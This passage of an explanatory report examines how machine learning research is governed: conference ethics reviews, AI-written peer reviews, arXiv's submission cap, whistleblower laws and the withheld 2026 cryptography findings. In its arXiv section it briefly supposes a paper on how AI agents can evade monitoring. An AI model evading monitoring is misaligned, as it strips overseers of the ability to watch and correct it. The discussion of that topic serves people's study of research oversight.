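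Conferences on computer networks have had such disputes for longer. In 2015 the programme committee of SIGCOMM, ACM's main networking conference, considered a paper on internet censorship. The researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge, to test which websites the browsers could reach. The tests might have drawn police attention to people in repressive countries by making them appear to visit banned sites. After long debates the committee published the paper with a statement of its ethical concerns at the top. Prunkl and colleagues take the case as evidence that such oversight is less effective when researchers have not yet agreed on what is acceptable.

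### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review can change a project more easily than a conference review can, because applicants get no grant money until they have completed it. They consider the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to other parts of the world, and commit to ways of reducing those risks. A panel of professors from different disciplines then discusses the plan with them and can ask for changes.

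In 2021, Michael Bernstein and his colleagues at Stanford evaluated the first year of the review they had created. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to submit future projects to it, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. The 95% confidence interval for that figure was 37% to 77%, which implies about 26 answers. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minorities, too narrow a range of people involved in planning the research, misuse, and unrepresentative datasets.

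Even the lower end of that interval would be a large effect for an ethics procedure. But the researchers were answering colleagues at their own university, and nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had skipped the review. The method also depends on grants, so it would not reach a company that pays for its own research.

NeurIPS may have influenced the Stanford review. Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the conference's ethics review as an impetus for their own. If so, the conference helped change how institutions approve research, which matters more than the few papers it has rejected. But Luccioni and colleagues were running the NeurIPS review themselves and do not quote any of the three institutions.

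### Finished work and other places to publish

Like impact statements, ethics reviews come too late to change most projects. Reviewers can ask authors to drop a dataset or explain a risk, but by then the authors have built the model and know how to build another. The schedule also leaves little time for major changes, as the one paper rejected in 2021 showed.

Authors can still publish a paper that a conference rejects. The NeurIPS template has an option for formatting a paper as a preprint, which authors can post online with their names before or after the review. They can also submit a rejected paper to another conference, whose reviewers may never learn of the ethical problem because NeurIPS does not publicly label the papers it flags for ethics review. In 2021, authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. Some probably withdrew because of poor technical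 reviews, but they could still publish the same work elsewhere.

Supporters can reply that the review was never meant to reject papers. Bengio and colleagues called it educational and wanted it to prompt reflection. A NeurIPS paper also counts for far more in a researcher's career than a preprint, so authors have reason to follow rules they know about. Some may have avoided a withdrawn dataset because they expected a flag, which a count of rejections would not show. The deterrent must be weaker for a company that mainly wants to use a method in its products.

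Human-subjects boards are common in American universities but much less available in some other countries, which also limits what the conference can require. Luccioni and colleagues therefore did not make authors obtain a board's approval. NeurIPS now asks authors without such a board to arrange an informal equivalent, such as a review by colleagues.

### More papers and AI-written reviews

Ethics review depends on careful technical reviewers, and conferences have found it harder to recruit enough of them. Between 2020 and 2025, submissions to the NeurIPS main track more than doubled, to 21,575. The 2025 programme chairs needed more than 20,000 reviewers and had to appoint many first-time area chairs. Koniusz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, warned that late and poor reviews threatened the conference's long-term sustainability. NeurIPS began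 to punish negligent reviewers through their own submissions, and rejected 11 papers that year because a co-author had been grossly negligent in reviewing.

AI made the problem worse. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) had 19,525 submissions and over 76,000 reviews. The organisers ran two AI detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written. They also checked the papers' references and rejected every paper in which at least three people had confirmed an invented source. Under ICLR's rules, authors who used AI extensively without disclosing it faced rejection, and the organisers treated any breach of the AI rules as a violation of the conference's code of ethics.

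*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers had broken its rules on using AI. These reviewers had been required to review in return for submitting their own papers.

In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors to write the text themselves. A commercial detector classified the entire text as AI-written in 28% of submissions, up from 8% the year before. The organisers (NeurIPS, 2026) rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, and asked for proof that another 123 had been written by their authors. They tested the detector on 159 papers published before ChatGPT, and all scored below 50%. On the datasets track, the share of sampled papers scoring at least 50% rose from 6% to 44% in a year.

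In 2020 and 2021 together, NeurIPS rejected five main-track papers on ethical grounds. But organisers seem willing to reject papers in large numbers when they can check a breach and it threatens their own reviewing. A paper's harm to outsiders is much harder to establish, and even ethics reviewers often disagree about it. ACM and IEEE have likewise mainly investigated misconduct in their own publications and events.

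The strain has also put reviewers' anonymity at risk. During ICLR's 2026 review, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that ICLR and NeurIPS use, and released the names of authors and reviewers for many papers. Reviewers reported threats and pressure to change their scores, and the organisers reset the scores and appointed new area chairs. Ethics reviewers rely on the same website to hide their names when they criticise a paper from a large company.

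NeurIPS probably has enough ethics reviewers for now. At the 2024 rate, reviewers would have flagged about 1,300 papers in 2025. With two reviews per paper, each of the 641 volunteers would have had about four reviews to write. Finding the papers that need ethics review is harder, because a hurried technical reviewer, or one who leaves the work to a chatbot, may not think about the ethics box. In 2021, when keyword searches were the obvious method, Bengio and colleagues recommended automatically searching all submissions for common problems. A language model could now read every paper for risks that the form does not list, including loss of control, and people could judge the papers it flags.

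## What machine learning researchers control today

NeurIPS can reject only the papers submitted to it. As of late 2026, much of the important work in machine learning does not pass through venues that researchers run, so they cannot fully govern the field through review.

### Work that no conference reviews

OpenAI submitted its GPT-3 paper to NeurIPS in 2020 with a long impact statement. In March 2023 it announced GPT-4 in a technical report that left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. No conference reviewed the report. According to Stanford University's AI Index, companies built nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, so they make decisions like this one for most of the leading models.

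There seems to be no count of how much research frontier AI companies leave unpublished. They still publish a lot, and some of the field's most influential methods first appeared at conferences. Google researchers, for example, presented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, at NeurIPS in 2017. But in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

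A leading AI model can be peer reviewed. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, and reviewers got it to add details about the training data and the model's safety. But DeepSeek had released R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download eight months earlier, and nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them.

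Other models stay inside the company for months. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes delays them. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime". The article doesn't name the models or its sources for this. If the article is right, people working for the government are the only outsiders who review some frontier models before release.

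### arXiv's monthly limit

A paper that no conference has accepted can still go on arXiv, the preprint server where most machine learning researchers post their work. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but they do not referee it. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter, in every subject, to two new papers a month.

Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, and moderators restricted the few who far exceeded it. AI tools removed that limit. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when it also received almost 9,000 support requests. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, adds that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than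 sixfold between 2024 and 2026, and that a rejected paper still counts as one of the author's two allowed submissions. arXiv called this submission limit a stopgap while it improved its moderation.

A rule like this is easy to enforce because software can do the counting. Its first results were modest. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives the October total as 42,152, a new record. October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with average growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The limit may have slowed the increase, but one month is too little data to tell.

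The rule also has an obvious gap, which the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the next day. It limits the person who submits a paper, not all its authors, so co-authors can take turns submitting. A group of five could still post ten papers a month. The rule doesn't affect the many researchers who never wrote more than two papers a month.

arXiv also has a penalty that depends on what a paper contains. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026), if there is "incontrovertible evidence" of it, such as references to papers that do not exist. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes a critic who doubted that arXiv's staff could do this on a large scale, and who noted that arXiv exists to share papers quickly and not to check their quality. For review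 articles and position papers in computer science, arXiv relies on peer review elsewhere as a filter, as The Decoder reported.

Like the conferences, arXiv punishes faults that are easy to prove. Neither of its rules depends on whether a result is dangerous. A paper on how AI agents can evade monitoring would count as one of its author's two submissions for the month, and a company that had used up its submissions could publish the paper on its own website.

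### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt's 2019 article *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* gives a more general reason to doubt self-government. By then companies, governments and societies had published dozens of sets of AI principles, and many resembled the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks:

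1. **Common aims.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and a doctor has a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. A developer works for a company whose interests may conflict with those of the people its system affects.
2. **A professional history.** Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and it has recorded the answers in oaths, codes and past cases. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of a good developer.
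3. **Tested methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and training that turn a principle into a decision about a particular patient. AI had few such methods, and little evidence that they worked.
4. **Legal and professional accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose a lawsuit and a licence. Outside a few areas such as data protection, nothing similar applied to developers.

The first point matters most for self-government. If developers and the public want different things, better training and a longer history will not resolve the conflict, because even developers who fully understand the public's interest still answer to an employer. Meiksins and Smith's comparison of engineers in six countries led to much the same conclusion.

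Mittelstadt thought ethics had some use. He recommended licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and he wanted critics to pay more attention to the ethics of companies and less to that of individual professionals.

One reply is that the comparison makes medicine look better than it was. American researchers left syphilis untreated in hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, for forty years, until a newspaper exposed the study in 1972. Doctors had codes, licences and a long history throughout. In 1974 Congress passed a law that led to compulsory review boards for research on people. Medicine's record is therefore easier to match, but it doesn't help the case for self-government, because it took a law to bring in safeguards that the profession had failed to provide.

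In *The Role of Professional Norms in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt agreed that AI work is not one profession with one code. But they argued that norms can still come from societies such as ACM and IEEE, from companies' own principles, and from employees who object to a project, as Google's did over Project Maven. In their view, such norms can guide conduct before legislators act and later give regulators and courts a standard for judging it. They conceded that enforcement was weak.

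Their account describes the field better than the comparison with medicine, because it does not require AI researchers to first become a profession organized the way doctors are. Its weakness is that norms come from several sources, and employers have far more power over researchers than professional societies do.

Two of Mittelstadt's gaps have narrowed since 2019. IEEE 7000 offers a method, though it has had little testing, and the EU's AI Act makes companies legally accountable. Neither gives individual researchers professional standing. The evidence that researchers share common aims is mixed. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But in a survey later that year of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences,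 between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. A society would struggle to write a strict safety rule for members who disagree that much about the danger.

### Letters from employees and a new association

The largest recent collective action by people in the field came from employees of AI companies rather than from a society. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

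Google's employees had appealed to their own company over Maven. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", a non-binding letter, appealed to the government instead, which suggests they thought neither their employers nor their professional bodies could slow the work on their own.

Employees have power when they are ready to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board gave way within days, but the staff had used their power to bring back an executive, not to stop a project. A threat to leave over safety would be harder to organise, since those most worried about a project may be a minority, and a rival company might hire them to do similar work.

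Some researchers have also founded new societies. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI there. The association brings together people who work on immediate harms, such as discrimination, and people who work on loss of control over AI, two groups that often ignore each other. It has much the same powers as ACM, but a rejection from its conference does less harm to a career than one from NeurIPS.

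### Legal protection for people who report danger

Lawmakers have begun to give AI workers a right they can enforce against an employer, which IEEE's hotline and court brief could not do. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI", arguing that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it protects people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. California's supreme court had made a similar distinction in the case of the aircraft parts inspector Richard Green.

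California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, lets certain employees report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

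| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | What it compels |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 act | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | Employers that retaliate can face a lawsuit and the employee's legal fees, and the largest developers must run an anonymous reporting channel |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger | Nothing while it remains a bill. It would let workers win back their jobs and double back pay |
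| EU whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Employers must prove that any punishment had nothing to do with the report |

California's act defines an employee narrowly. A programmer in a product team who noticed a danger by chance might not qualify, although the state's general law would still protect a report of something illegal. Blankenzee, the programmer analyst among the BART engineers, might have had the same problem. The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. The EU directive protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time.

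These laws protect people who speak up but do not require anybody to stop a project. The attorney general can seek penalties if a company has broken the act, but has no general power under it to block a dangerous model. The laws also leave an employee to decide alone whether a worry is serious enough to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit in Berlin, passes insiders' anonymous questions to independent experts. It does some of what IEEE's volunteers did in 1996, but is not part of a professional society.

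### The withheld cryptography results

Late in 2026 two companies had to decide whether to publish a result that could do harm, as conference reviewers sometimes have with papers on surveillance or hacking. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but very slow to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, for example, but the best public methods for recovering them from the product would take far too long to be useful. Anyone who found a much faster method could read messages that everybody else thought were secure.

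On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had been testing unreleased models and, independently of the other, had discovered that some cryptographic methods used to secure the internet are weaker than people thought. The flaws are mathematical, so a software update cannot repair them and users must replace the affected methods. They do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

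Anthropic had treated two other findings differently that year, which helps to show the rule it was following:

| Finding | Danger to systems in use | Who heard first | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method | None, since nobody had deployed it | HAWK's designers in June, with advance copies to government and industry | July 2026, with a notice on NIST's public mailing list |
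| Quantum attack on some lattice-based methods, a family that includes post-quantum standards | Remote, since it needs a quantum computer far beyond any in existence | Outsiders whom Anthropic told privately in November | 30 November 2026 |
| Unnamed weaknesses in cryptography in use | Serious if others find them before users switch | The US government | Withheld |

Anthropic described the HAWK procedure as responsible disclosure, the custom among security researchers of warning those affected before telling the public. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, uses the lattice episode as a case study in handling such news and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. In all three cases, Anthropic seems to have weighed the danger to working systems against the value of letting others check the work. Withholding is easiest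 to defend in the third case, because replacing an encryption method takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

When researchers withhold their findings, outsiders can't check them. Researchers who publish a complete attack can release the code so that anyone can confirm that it recovers secret keys. Subtler results, which only speed up an attack, are harder to check. Researchers can supply a proof that a computer checks, but according to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem means what the researchers say it does. Nobody outside a small group could run either kind of check on the withheld findings. The companies also said that they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but declined to publish exact dates, so the public can't check that claim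 either.

### The government's request and the objections

VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work.

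VandeHei was unsure whether all three complied. Two unnamed people told Reuters that all three had, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. One of them said that Anthropic had been holding off since October and that Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The joint statement does not mention a pause. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

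Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, objected to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, accepts that companies should disclose dangerous findings with care, and welcomes closer cooperation with security agencies. But people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less research would give everyone less reason to trust encryption. And no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

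Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that telling the laboratories to stop is unwise and will not work. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government. This criticism has force because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has a reason to keep quiet about a weakness that lets it read other people's messages.

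The companies, the government and Goldwasser largely agreed about disclosure but disagreed about whether to continue the research. The companies quoted Goldwasser's case against slowing research in their statement, although Reuters reported that they had already paused theirs. They may have wanted to keep the government's goodwill while arguing for the freedom to resume. Altman said publicly that such decisions belonged to the government, because encryption was a "huge national security issue" and "a little bit of special case".

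### The part that societies played

No professional society appears to have had a part in deciding to withhold the results or pause the work. The closest thing to such involvement was the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which appeared in late November amid rumours of a breakthrough. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that its website listed 21 cryptographers from universities, research institutes and industry, all serving in a personal capacity. The group offers advice on disclosure and on notifying affected organisations. It had not said how it would choose cases, whether it had any formal authority or whether its work was connected with the AI findings. A security researcher at Anthropic announced the group but said it was independent of the company.

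Societies played a much larger part in a similar dispute in the 1970s. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee and IEEE member, wrote to IEEE that presenting and publishing papers on cryptography could break American export law. IEEE left its authors responsible for complying with the law. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who had helped invent public-key cryptography, still presented his group's work at an IEEE symposium that October. The American Council on Education later convened a group to settle the matter, with members nominated by ACM, IEEE and several other societies. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. George Davida, the IEEE Computer Society's nominee, dissented.

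The societies had a say then because researchers published in their journals and presented at their meetings. In 2026 the researchers were employees, their companies owned the findings, and neither company needed a journal to publish them or a society's permission to withhold them. The societies still had an indirect influence, because the companies justified their testing by the custom of trusting cryptography that has survived attack, which researchers built over decades of conferences and public competitions.

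### Who should set the limits

One argument for leaving the limits to government is competition. A company that stops a promising line of research alone may only leave it to a rival, whereas the NSA could ask three companies at once to stop. A government can also inspect what researchers never publish and punish those who break its rules. VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the technical staff to test top models and handle a sudden failure of encryption. A government arguably also has more right to decide, because voters can remove it but have no say over a laboratory's managers or a society's ethics committee.

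Government control can also fail or be abused. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption, and failed. A secret request is hard to challenge, and a future administration could use one to delay a model for political reasons. American rules also do not bind a laboratory in China. These objections apply more to secret and purely national control than to public laws with defined powers and a right to appeal in court.

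People who trust researchers' norms reply that legislation comes too late. In July 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines two years later. In 2026 Anthropic warned HAWK's designers before any rule required it to, and the companies were already reporting their more serious findings in December, when the NSA's proposed rules were still a draft. Researchers also notice dangers first because they run the experiments.

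The two cases support this argument only in part. The biologists' pause held partly because most of them depended on government grants, which also gave force to the guidelines that followed. The AI companies had their own reasons to be careful with cryptography, since broken encryption would expose their systems, customers and model weights. Delaying its most profitable model to follow a norm would cost a company far more. The researchers who followed the norm in 2026 also had their employers' agreement, and there is no public example of a laboratory's staff withholding a dangerous result, or pausing an experiment, against the company's wishes.
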